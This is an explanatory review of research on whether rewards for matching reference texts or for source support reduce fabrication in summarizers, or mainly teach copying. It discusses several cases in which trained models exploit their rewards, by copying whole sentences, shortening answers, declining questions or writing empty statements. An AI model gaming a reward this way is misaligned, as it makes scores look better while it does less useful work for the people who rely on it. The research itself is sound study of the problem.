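# Do rewards tied to reference texts replace fabrication with unhelpful copying?

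## What sources, references and rewards are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and automatic summaries, write fluent text whether or not they have anything to base it on. Some of what they write isn't supported by the document they are given or, if there is no document, by known facts. Most of the research literature calls this hallucination; fabrication is a plainer word for it. One way to reduce it is to train the model with a reward, a score that rises when the output resembles a trusted text or is supported by one. But the easiest way to agree with a text is to repeat it, and a model that has learned to repeat may fabricate less without becoming more useful.

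A program that summarizes news articles should produce text that is brief, true to the article, and useful to someone who won't read the article. Reprinting the whole article would be true and useful but not brief. Copying the first sentence would be brief and true, but useful only if the reporter put the right information there. A program that writes freely may produce a brief sentence that would be very useful if it were true, but is false.

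### Faithful, factual, extractive, abstractive

The usual definitions come from research on summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a fabrication as any part of a summary that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document are not fabrications. A summary with no fabrications is faithful.

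A summary can be factual, meaning true of the world, without being faithful to its article. One article in the collection covered the race for mayor of London without naming the year. A summarizer correctly added "2016", as did the journalist who wrote the published summary. The added year is factual but not faithful. A summary that repeats a wrong name from its article is faithful but not factual.

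In 2020, true additions were too rare to make the strict definition unfair. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check summaries of 500 BBC articles, and they found fabrications in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries that systems produced. Over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. These rates are out of date because current models have far more factual knowledge, but researchers still disagree about definitions. Maynez and colleagues thought true additions were acceptable if they made a summary better, and saw no consensus among researchers. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, still found that definitions of "hallucination rate" vary widely, so fabrication rates from different papers are often not comparable.

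An extractive summary consists of wording copied from the source. An abstractive summary puts the content in new words, and may condense it or combine points from distant parts of it. For *Newsroom*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) collected 1.3 million summaries that 38 news publishers had attached to their own articles. These ranged from sentences copied nearly whole to sentences that barely shared a phrase with the article. Copying is therefore not a fault in itself, since professional editors do it too.

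### Two texts that go by the name of "reference"

The word "reference" causes a lot of confusion in this field because people use it for two kinds of text with opposite roles in training.

The source text is the document in the prompt that the model has to summarize or answer from, and the model can copy from it word for word. The reference text is an example summary or answer, written by a person or a stronger model, and a scoring program compares the output with it. The model in training does not have the reference text in its prompt, so it cannot copy from it. It can only learn, over thousands of examples, what such texts tend to look like. If the example summaries of road closures usually give a duration, the model will learn to give a duration, and it may still do so when the article contains none. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reference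 answers alongside a "reference model", which is a copy of the language model from before the training. A KL penalty discourages the model in training from drifting away from that copy.

A reference-overlap reward rises with the number of words an output shares with the reference text. A source-support reward rises when a checker classifies the output as supported by the source text, and it needs no reference text. Many checkers are classifiers that estimate entailment, which means that one text must be true if another is. Maynez and colleagues gave an early reason to prefer these checkers when they found that entailment measures followed human judgments of faithfulness more closely than word overlap did.

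Copying from the source can earn a high reward under either scheme. A source-support reward favors copying because nothing has better support in a document than the document's own sentences. With a reference-overlap reward, copying raises the reward only to the extent that the people who wrote the reference texts copied from the source themselves. Where they did, a model that copies the right sentence from the article will match many of the words in the hidden summary.

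Some tasks have no source text. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow general instructions, mostly about writing, and scored the outputs against reference answers. People had written 45.2% of the reference answers in the pool, and language models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. With no document in the prompt, a model has little to copy except the wording of the request, though it can still learn to imitate the reference answers more loosely. Such experiments can provide evidence about fabrication, but they cannot show whether a model given a document would have started copying from it.

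### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning uses scores to change a model's behaviour. For text, the training program repeats four steps many times.

1. Sample. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Score. A program or another model gives each output a number, the reward.
3. Make the high scorers likelier. In the common method called group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, describes and which Chang and colleagues also use, the program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each output. It then adjusts the model so that outputs above the average become more probable and outputs below it less so.
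4. Charge for drift. The program takes something off for moving away from the reference model.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the charge into the reward itself:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y given x) / ρ(y given x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output and r is the plain score. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the output, and ρ is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The log term lowers the reward for an output that has become much likelier than it used to be, and β sets the strength of this penalty. Averaged over the model's outputs, the log term is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

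Training includes the penalty because scores are imperfect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model trained only to maximize a learned reward may exploit that reward's errors. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to write positive text, they relied on the penalty to keep the results coherent. It is now less clear how strong the penalty needs to be. DeepSeek-AI reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists four recent works that improved performance by dropping it. There is good reason to doubt that these findings apply to summaries, because a bad summary can earn a high overlap score in many ways, whereas a mathematical answer is either right or wrong.

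None of the four steps refers to truth. The third step considers only which outputs score above their neighbours, so the result depends entirely on what the score measures.

### The formulas

ROUGE is a family of scores for summaries, and ROUGE-1 counts single words. Let m be the number of words that the output and the reference text share, where a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both. Precision is m divided by the length of the output, and recall is m divided by the length of the reference text. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to:

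ROUGE-1 F1 = 2m / (output length + reference length)

The "R" in ROUGE stands for "recall-oriented", but recall alone favours long outputs because every extra word could match. Papers now commonly report F1, as *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) does for machine-written peer reviews. Question-answering researchers use the same calculation for short answers and call it token F1.

BLEU comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, started from the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU looks at runs of one, two, three and four words. For each run length n, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's runs that also occur in a reference text. A cap on repeats stops a program from scoring by writing the same matching phrase over and over. The score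 is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if the output is longer than the reference text, and otherwise exp(1 − reference length / output length)

Without the penalty for short outputs, a program could score well by writing one safe four-word phrase. Long outputs need no separate penalty because their unmatched words already lower the precision. With several reference texts, a run of words counts as matched if any of them contains it, which allows some differences in wording.

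Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to compare translation systems over a whole collection of texts, and it is less reliable for scoring single outputs during training. Gehrmann recounts how researchers tried overlap scores as rewards for translation, image captions and summaries, and how models learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. Scores based on meaning reduced the problem, and researchers later moved to rewards learned from human preferences. Chang and colleagues returned to BLEU largely because it takes little compute and can score outputs up to 48 times faster than a reward model with 8 billion parameters. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that BLEU penalizes valid paraphrases and often comes out near zero with a single reference text, and Jiang and colleagues object that matching runs of words misses the key content that people care about.

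Coverage and density measure how much of an output comes word for word from the source text. To compute them, Grusky and colleagues read the output from its first word. At each point they mark the longest run of words that also occurs in the source, called a fragment, and continue after it. If there is no such run, they mark the word as new and move to the next one.

Coverage = sum of the fragment lengths / output length

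Density = sum of the squared fragment lengths / output length

In the paper's example, a ten-word summary contains one copied fragment of three words and one of four. Its coverage is 7/10 = 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. The measures differ because density squares the length of each fragment. A summary that borrows single words from all over the article can have both coverage and density near 1, while a summary consisting of one copied twenty-word sentence has a coverage of 1 and a density of 20.

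### The Mill Road bridge

A small invented case shows how far apart these numbers can lie. The source text is one sentence:

"The council closed the Mill Road bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks in two supports."

The reference text is "Mill Road bridge shut for six months over cracks". The source doesn't support "six months". The editor may have known it from elsewhere, as writers of real reference summaries sometimes do. The model writes three outputs.

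| Output | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: "The council closed the Mill Road bridge on Monday" | 0.33 | 0 | 1.0 | 9 |
| Paraphrase: "Cracked supports force closure of Mill Road bridge" | 0.35 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Fabrication: "Mill Road bridge shut for six months" | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1.29 |

The copy and the reference text have nine words each and share three ("Mill", "Road", "bridge"), so the copy's F1 is 6/18. The whole copy is a single fragment of the source, which gives a coverage of 9/9 and a density of 81/9. The paraphrase shares the same three words with the reference text but has only eight words, so its F1 is 6/17. Its fragments are "supports" and "Mill Road bridge", which give a coverage of 4/8 and a density of 10/8. All seven words of the fabrication occur in the reference text, so its F1 is 14/16. Only "Mill Road bridge" comes from the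 source, which gives a coverage of 3/7 and a density of 9/7.

BLEU scores the copy and the paraphrase even lower, at zero, because it multiplies the precisions for runs of one to four words and neither text shares a four-word run with the reference. (Chang and colleagues smooth the score to avoid this.) Every run of one to four words in the fabrication appears in the reference, so only the brevity penalty lowers its score, to exp(1 − 9/7) = 0.75.

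The faulty reference text only partly explains why the fabrication scores highest. Even without "for six months" in the reference text, the fabrication gets an F1 of 0.62, against 0.43 for the paraphrase and 0.40 for the copy, because it happens to contain the word "shut".

Suppose the three outputs form one training group. If the reward is ROUGE-1 F1, which measures overlap with the reference text, the average is 0.52. The fabrication scores 0.35 above the average and the two faithful sentences score below it, so the training step makes the fabrication more likely and the faithful sentences less likely. If the reward is instead coverage, which measures overlap with the source, the average is 0.64. The copy scores 0.36 above that, and the training step makes the paraphrase and the fabrication less likely. Neither reward favours the paraphrase, although it is the only output that gives the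 reason for the closure.

Coverage, however, is different from a source-support reward. A perfect support checker would give 1 to the copy, 1 to the paraphrase and 0 to the fabrication. Training would then make the two faithful sentences equally more likely, so in principle the reward doesn't favour copying. In practice, a strict or clumsy checker might reject the paraphrase because of the word "force". The source says the closure came after the cracks were discovered, but leaves the reader to infer that one caused the other, as most people would. If paraphrases lose a few points this way and copies never do, training will unintentionally push the model towards copying.

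Copied wording also does not guarantee faithfulness. "Engineers closed the council on Monday" is false, even though it uses only words from the source and therefore has a coverage of 1.0. Its density of 1.67 suggests that it rearranges fragments of the source, but density does not show whether the rearrangement is faithful.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. Some think fewer fabrications mostly mean more copying, a suspicion that goes back at least to Ziegler and colleagues, who described their own trained summarizers as "smart copiers". Others think a well-chosen reward can reduce fabrication without increasing copying. They can point to *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021), whose method for choosing among candidate summaries produced summaries that were both more faithful and less extractive than an ordinary model's. Long, Wu and colleagues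 (2025) defend a third view in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, that copying is the right behaviour because a copied passage is its own evidence.

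## The view that fewer fabrications mostly means more copying

People who hold this view accept that rewards can reduce fabrication. They claim that most of the reduction comes from copying, so a model that fabricates less after training has usually not become better at putting things in its own words. The argument runs as follows:

1. A sentence copied from the source text is nearly always faithful to it.
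2. Copying is easier for a model to learn than sound paraphrase.
3. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever habits already earn above-average rewards.
4. So when training punishes fabrication, a model will learn to copy before it learns to paraphrase soundly, and it may never learn to paraphrase soundly at all.

There is good recent evidence that copied sentences are more likely to be supported by the source. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from passages in the prompt. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more words from the passages. An automatic checker judged other sentences unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the set of questions. Two other checkers found the gap in almost every comparison, and human labelers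 also found it in a separate set of answers.

Paraphrasing is also harder than copying, because a model has to keep track of who did what while it changes the words, and to merge two sentences it has to work out how they relate. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, give an example of a failed merger. An article reported the death of a woman born on March 5, 1898, and a summarizer, using only words from the article, wrote that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898".

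The effect on the reward is simple arithmetic. Suppose the reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the checker accepts. Pham and colleagues show that it then equals

R = sₐ + ρ (s_c − sₐ)

where ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, s_c is the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and sₐ is the same share for the model's own sentences. For the model Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, s_c was 0.958 and sₐ was 0.847. An answer with no copied sentences can therefore expect a reward of 0.85, one that is half copied 0.90, and one that is entirely copied 0.96. The reward rises by 0.11 although the model has not written a single better sentence of its own.

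As in the bridge example, an accurate paraphrase gets the same reward as a copy. Copying gets a higher reward on average only because some paraphrases fail, so the better a model paraphrases, the less incentive it has to copy. On ClapNQ, where each question comes with a single passage, 3.6% of the sentences the same model wrote in its own words failed, compared with 1.1% of those it copied, so copying more would raise its reward very little.

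### The "smart copiers" of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues found this pattern without designing for it. They started with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and hired labelers to choose the best of four summaries. They used 60,000 of these choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts which summary people will prefer, and then trained GPT-2 to score highly on it. They did this for Reddit posts and for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They told the labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but didn't tell them to penalize copying.

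The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. The researchers read 30 of its summaries from each collection and judged 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, meaning that the source supported every statement. For a supervised model, which learns by imitating reference summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. That model paraphrased, but it often swapped names or joined sentences that didn't belong together.

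They also trained a third model by starting with the supervised one and training it further on human preferences. It copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, and they judged 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries accurate. That is three more than the supervised model on Reddit and one more on news, which could easily be chance with samples this small. As the argument predicts, training on human preferences brought a large gain in accuracy only where it also brought wholesale copying. However, the researchers graded their own models and read only 30 summaries in each case.

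The copying was selective. On news articles, the trained model's summaries began with the article's first three words 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% when the article opened with a preamble such as "Winner:". On Reddit posts, the model nearly always skipped opening greetings. Ziegler and colleagues didn't attribute this to the reward, because GPT-2 already skipped preambles before the training.

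The researchers offered two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 copied occasionally before any training, its copies were accurate, and the labelers' choices reinforced them. The other is that labelers took a shortcut by mainly looking for copying, since checking that a sentence appears in the article takes much less time than checking that a paraphrase is right. The researchers collected labels continuously while the model trained, and they say they failed to detect this shortcut and penalize it.

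The shortcut would explain labeler preferences that accuracy alone does not. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases. They chose the first three sentences of the source over the human summary even more often, 97% and 89% of the time. On Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with the labelers' pick among four summaries only 46% of the time. They agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 25%.

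If the copying came from labelers taking a shortcut, supervising them better should stop it. But if copying is simply the easiest way to be accurate, any reward that punishes fabrication will tend to produce it.

Several of the same researchers worked on *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which changed the things that had gone wrong. They trained their labelers until labelers and researchers agreed on 77% of comparisons between two summaries, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. They also used models with up to 6.7 billion parameters and always started from a supervised model. Their results show that training on human preferences can improve accuracy without more copying. This time labelers rated the model trained on human preferences more accurate than the supervised model, and it copied slightly less. In its Reddit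 summaries, 46.0% of the word pairs also occurred in the post, against 48.9% for the supervised model.

That doesn't settle which explanation was right in 2019, because the labelers, model size and starting point all changed together, and Ziegler and colleagues had already seen a supervised start reduce copying. Stiennon and colleagues also found that their well-trained labelers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, and the researchers mostly agreed with them after checking by hand. This counts against the shortcut explanation, since some of the apparent laziness in 2019 may have been good judgment about poor reference summaries.

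Ziegler and colleagues' reward didn't use the reference summaries, so their experiment is evidence about training that punishes fabrication, not about rewards for overlap with a reference. The copying model had a lower average ROUGE score against the reference summaries than the supervised model did, at 11.2 against 11.9 on Reddit and 28.7 against 31.1 on news. A ROUGE reward would therefore have reversed the ranking of the two models. But it wouldn't have ruled out copying on news, where the first three sentences of the article scored 31.6, higher than either model.

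### What copied sentences hide in an average

When a summarizer copies most of its sentences, its average faithfulness is a poor measure of how well it writes the rest. Durmus and colleagues therefore removed every sentence copied exactly from all or part of a source sentence. They then had annotators assess 200 of the remaining sentences from each summarizer.

Summarizers trained on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose reference summaries stay fairly close to the source, were faithful in 64% to 95% of these sentences. Those trained on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very abstractive one-sentence summaries, were faithful in only 39% to 61%. Durmus and colleagues concluded that the models of the time faced a trade-off between abstractiveness and faithfulness.

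Their own figures include an exception, in which a better model was both more abstractive and more faithful. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, 39% of the three-word runs in sentences from a system called BERTSUM were new, against 13% for a pointer-generator network, an older design with a built-in copying mechanism. BERTSUM's sentences were faithful 95% of the time, compared with 70% for the older network's.

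This difference disappears if the copied sentences are included. About 70% of the pointer-generator network's sentences were copies of the kind that Durmus and colleagues removed. If all of those were faithful, about 91% of its sentences would be faithful overall. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, included the copied sentences and measured 92.5% for a pointer-generator network on the same collection. That was the highest rate among five systems, and BERTSUM's was 90.0%. The overall rates therefore favor the pointer-generator network, even though it was much worse at writing its own sentences.

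### The control curve

A fair test of a method for reducing fabrication would compare it with a plain model that copies equally often. Ladhak and colleagues built such a comparison. They define effective faithfulness as a system's faithfulness minus that of a plain model at the same level of copying.

To get models that copy to different degrees, they sorted their training examples by the coverage of the reference summary and split them into four quarters. They then trained BART separately on each quarter, with nothing added to improve faithfulness. One of their two collections was Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. For 200 articles, three annotators each judged whether a model's output was faithful, and the score is the average percentage who said yes. Joining the four results gives a control curve, which shows how much faithfulness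 a model can gain from copying alone.

The table gives coverage as a percentage. The fourth column reads the curve off by drawing straight lines between neighbouring quarters.

| Summarizer (Gigaword) | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at same coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with least copying | 50.25 | 71.83 | | |
| Next quarter | 60.57 | 79.50 | | |
| Next quarter | 73.64 | 86.67 | | |
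| Quarter with most copying | 86.94 | 89.17 | | |
| Ordinary model, all the data | 76.12 | 83.33 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.55 | 87.17 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.23 | 86.33 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Learned selector | 64.58 | 84.17 | 81.7 | +2.5 |
| Oracle | 63.55 | 98.00 | 81.1 | +16.9 |

Faithfulness rises by 17 points from the quarter with the least copying to the quarter with the most, though no one did anything to make these models more faithful. Most of this gain comes before coverage reaches about 74. The next 13 points of coverage add only 2.5 points of faithfulness.

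Loss truncation and DAE training were recent methods for reducing fabrication. Loss truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst. DAE training uses a checker to find the words of each reference summary that the source supports, and trains the model on those words only. Neither uses a reinforcement-learning reward, unlike the entailment-based training that critics of this view cite. Both methods beat the ordinary model, the usual comparison in papers, by three points or more, but neither beat the curve. The gaps of 0.6 and 1.2 points are too small to show that they did worse than the curve, because 200 articles leave a sampling error of around two points.

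Ladhak and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement from these methods came from more copying. That seems too strong for Gigaword. Loss truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points, which on that part of the curve corresponds to a gain of only about 0.6 points in faithfulness, but faithfulness rose by 3.8 points. Most of that gain brought the model up to the curve, because the ordinary model was well below it. It is safer to conclude that loss truncation did no better than ordinary training on a more extractive part of the data. On their other dataset, Wikihow's how-to articles, they report that DAE training beat the curve, but the Wikihow figures in the paper's tables are inconsistent with one another.

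The curve may also exaggerate the effect of copying. A headline's coverage falls when it contains a name or number missing from its source sentence, so examples with fabricated details will tend to land in the quarters with less copying. The training data in those quarters contained fewer copied words but probably also more fabrications, and sorting by coverage cannot separate the effects of the two.

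Ladhak and colleagues also ran three automatic faithfulness checkers on the Gigaword summarizers, and all three gave higher average scores to the models that copied more. The human annotators also found those models more faithful, so this alone doesn't prove that the checkers are biased. But it does make a rising score from such a checker, in evaluation or as a training reward, weak evidence that a model has learned to paraphrase better. Anyone reporting such a score should include coverage.

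### Faithful outputs that copied less

The two bottom rows of the table come from the same paper and are its best evidence against the view. For the oracle, Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgments to pick the most faithful of the four models' outputs for each article, preferring the more abstractive where there was a choice. The selected outputs had 98% faithfulness and a coverage of 63.55, which is well below the ordinary model's coverage of 76.12.

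The 98% figure is somewhat inflated, because the same labels were used to choose the outputs and to score them, and some outputs will have been chosen because their annotators were lenient. Still, for almost every article, at least one of four ordinary models wrote something that annotators accepted, often without heavy copying. The models could produce faithful paraphrases but lacked a way to distinguish them from unfaithful ones.

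The learned selector was meant to do that without human help when choosing. Ladhak and colleagues further trained an existing checker on their human judgments, then used it to score outputs for articles not used in its training. The selector picked the most abstractive output that passed a threshold. Compared with the ordinary model, coverage fell by more than 11 points and faithfulness rose slightly, from 83.33 to 84.17. That put the selector about 2.5 points above the curve. Five other threshold settings also landed above it, by 0.1 to 2.7 points, but they all used the same articles, so they are not independent confirmations.

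This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, because with a good enough checker, the highest-scoring outputs in each sampled group could include faithful paraphrases. But the selector's advantage is small compared with the oracle's 17 points, which suggests that its checker often rejected sound paraphrases or accepted unsound ones. The checker also worked poorly on these summaries until it was trained further.

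### Making the same model copy less

Ladhak and colleagues had to train a separate model for each level of copying. Dreyer and colleagues instead took one trained model and changed how much it copied while it was writing. Each fragment of f words copied from the source multiplies the probability of a summary by

2^(−f² / h²)

where h sets the strength of the penalty. With h = 4, a copied run of four words halves the probability and a run of eight words divides it by 16. As with density, squaring the length makes long runs count most. Turning the factor upside down rewards copying instead.

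They produced 17 sets of summaries in this way, from models trained on different collections, and had people judge 600 summaries from each set, 10,200 in all. They measured abstractiveness with a score from near 0 for verbatim copying to near 100 for text that shares hardly any wording with the source. They use "factuality" to mean agreement with the source, which this report calls "faithfulness".

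Every model became less faithful as its abstractiveness rose. The model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles went from 94.8% faithful at an abstractiveness of 9.7 to 76.7% at 70.8. The penalty itself may have caused some of this drop, since it forces a model away from the words it would otherwise have chosen, which could produce errors even in a model that normally paraphrases well.

What a model was trained on mattered more than how much it copied. At an abstractiveness of 50, the trend lines suggest that the model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles would be 84.4% faithful and the one trained on XSum 56.7%. That gap of almost 28 points is larger than the 18 points the first model lost across nearly its whole range of abstractiveness.

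Poor reference summaries are a likely reason. XSum uses the opening sentence of a BBC article as the summary of the rest, and Ladhak and colleagues avoided the dataset because almost 77% of its reference summaries contain fabrications. Dreyer and colleagues came close to testing this explanation directly. They trained two models on Multi-News, where each summary covers a group of articles, and cut the source text to 800 words for one model and 500 for the other. The reference summaries stayed the same, so more of their claims had no support in the 500-word sources. At equal abstractiveness, the model trained on those shorter sources was 64.4% faithful, compared with 68.9% for the other model. Models evidently learn to fabricate from reference texts that go beyond the source, which is a different problem from paraphrasing badly.

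Moderate pressure against copying did fairly little harm. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the penalty with h = 4 raised abstractiveness from 17.6 to 43.5 and lowered faithfulness from 91.2% to 87.0%. Human judges who compared the two versions for informativeness and coherence preferred the one that copied less. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, barely changed, from 41.0 to 41.5, while density fell from 15.4 to 4.6. A reward based on ROUGE-L would therefore have done very little to encourage or discourage copying long passages.

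### Models of 2025 and 2026

All of these summarizers are old and weak by current standards, so the relation may not hold for newer models. The most direct evidence is from Pham and colleagues, who trained Qwen3.5-9B with group relative policy optimization and a reward equal to the share of supported sentences. With no KL penalty, the reward on ASQA rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100. The share of words copied in runs of five or more rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. Fabrication fell because the model copied more and because it wrote very little.

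They also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, rather than scoring new samples during training. In one version, they chose pairs in which both answers copied to nearly the same degree, so that neither had an advantage from copying more. The copied share still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%. This supports the idea that models copy more from the source when training favours supported answers, even if copying itself isn't rewarded.

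But models have other easy ways to fabricate less besides copying. When Pham and colleagues added a KL penalty, the same model's copying barely changed, at 39.2%, and the reward still rose to 92.3. The model declined to answer 14.7% of the questions, up from 6.1%, and more of its sentences added nothing to what the question already implied. When they subtracted points for copying, it declined 64.5% of the questions. The results also depended on the model. With the KL penalty, Llama-3.2-3B went from 40.3% copied words to 49.4% on average over five sets of questions, while Qwen3.5-4B fell from 29.8% to 22.7% and declined far more often. The argument therefore needs amending to say that a reward for support pushes a model towards whatever is easiest, which may be copying, declining to answer or making empty statements.

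Changing the reward can also reduce fabrication without increasing copying. Pham and colleagues gave credit only for supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added something to the question. On all four models, copying fell, and so did the error rate among self-written sentences that added something. The median drop in the error rate was 38% across 20 combinations of model and question set.

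For summaries, the nearest recent experiment changes how the model generates text, without any training. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) raised the probability of any word that, together with the word before it, forms a pair found in the source. Annotators compared summaries of 50 articles that Llama 3.1 8B wrote with and without this change. They judged the version with more copying more faithful for nine articles, less faithful for four and no different for the other 37. Iyer and Caragea consider this a significant improvement, but a nine-to-four split could easily be chance. The change also halved the number of words that the summaries shared with the reference summaries but not with the articles. If extra copying helps a current model this little, its paraphrases may already be fairly faithful, although 50 articles are too few to be sure.

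*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that in summaries of whole books by GPT-4o, Claude and Llama models, fabrications were about equally common at every level of abstraction. This finding is not about copying, because "abstraction" here means how general a point is, and a very general point can still use the book's own words.

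No one seems to have published measurements of copying against faithfulness for the leading models of late 2026, but there is a hint in the results for Pham and colleagues' four models. On ASQA, the checker rejected the smallest model's own sentences 18.5 percentage points more often than its copied ones, while the gap for the largest model was 11.1 points. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, the largest model's gap was only slightly smaller than the smallest model's, at 20.9 points against 23.0. Better models may have less to gain from copying when they answer factual questions, but still a good deal to gain when they explain something at length.

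## The view that rewards can reduce fabrication without copying

People who hold this view agree that copying is an easy way to be faithful, but they don't think a model has to copy to be faithful. They argue that a good checker can train a model to stop fabricating, and that a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour will keep it writing in its own words.

Supporters of this view rely on two kinds of experiment. In summarization, researchers have trained models with source-support rewards and then measured how much the models copied from the article. Those results bear directly on the dispute. In instruction following, researchers have trained models with reference-overlap rewards, mostly on prompts without a document to copy from. Good results there show that word overlap can be a useful reward, but they are weak evidence about copying.

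### An entailment reward for summaries

The main summarization experiment is in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023). Roit and colleagues first trained T5, a family of language models from Google, to imitate the reference summaries in XSum, the BBC collection. Those summaries often contain fabrications, so they then used reinforcement learning to correct the model.

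The reward came from an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters. It takes an article and a summary, and outputs "1" if the article supports the summary and "0" if not. The summarizer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The entailment reward was zero for every token except the last, a marker that ends the summary. The reward for that token was the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to "1". This single score covered the whole summary and did not show which words the article did not support.

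They combined this with a KL penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. Added up over a whole summary, the reward is

R = (1 − α) log p − α log [π(y given x) / ρ(y given x)]

Here p is the classifier's probability that the article supports the summary. The second term is the KL penalty from Ziegler and colleagues' formula, with the supervised model as the reference model. The weight α balances support from the article against staying close to the supervised model. The formula doesn't use reference summaries, so this stage of training doesn't need them.

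A small change in α makes a large difference. If a change of wording raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, then with α = 0.1 it is worth making as long as the new summary becomes no more than about 200 times as likely as it was under the supervised model. With α = 0.2, the limit is about 10 times. Roit and colleagues trained one version with each setting, but they also sampled with more randomness in the version with the weaker penalty, so α is not the only difference.

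| Summarizer (T5, 11 billion parameters) | Entailed (%) | Coverage (%) | Density | Words | Supported (%) | Salient (%) | Concise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.93 | 68.93 | 0.79 | 21.69 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Supervised, filtered data | 74.54 | 69.21 | 0.81 | 20.74 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.17 | 72.08 | 0.91 | 20.14 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
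| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.66 | 75.03 | 0.98 | 17.72 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |

The last three columns are human judgments. Eleven trained raters evaluated summaries of 100 articles, with three raters per summary. They answered each question yes or no, with instructions to answer no for even a slight flaw. "Salient" roughly means that the summary picks out what matters in the article.

The "Entailed" column uses the same classifier that supplied the reward, so a rise there is unsurprising. The human ratings are better evidence. Under the strict standard for those ratings, the share of summaries with something unsupported fell from about 73% to 43% with the weaker penalty. Scores also rose from 41.08 to 54.84 on a separate automatic check, which compares answers to questions about the summary and the article.

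Copying rose much less, with coverage up 6 points and density up 0.19. An 18-word summary copied verbatim has a density of 18, so given the averages in the table, at most about one summary in 70 could have been such a copy. The typical copied word belonged to a fragment of about 1.3 words, up from 1.1 (density divided by coverage). By contrast, the "smart copiers" that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 took whole sentences from their sources.

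After the training, the summaries had higher coverage but fewer words from the article. Multiplying coverage by length gives the number of words per summary that also occur in the article, which fell from about 15.0 to 13.3. Coverage rose because the number of words that don't occur there fell proportionally more, from 6.7 to 4.4.

The 6-point increase in coverage seems to explain only a small part of the gain in faithfulness. On the steepest part of the control curve that Ladhak and colleagues drew for headlines, a 6-point increase in coverage corresponded to a gain of about 4.5 points in faithfulness. Human raters found a gain of 29 points in Roit and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is inexact because the two datasets differ and Roit and colleagues did not draw their own control curve.

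Their results for the smallest T5 model, which has 220 million parameters, suggest something similar. After the model was trained with the weaker penalty, the classifier accepted 79.90% of its summaries, but only 62.01% of those from FactPegasus, a rival method for making summaries more faithful. FactPegasus copied more, with a coverage of 78.33 against 76.06 and a density of 1.42 against 1.06. The comparison favors the T5 model, which was trained using that classifier, but it shows that more copying need not go with more entailment.

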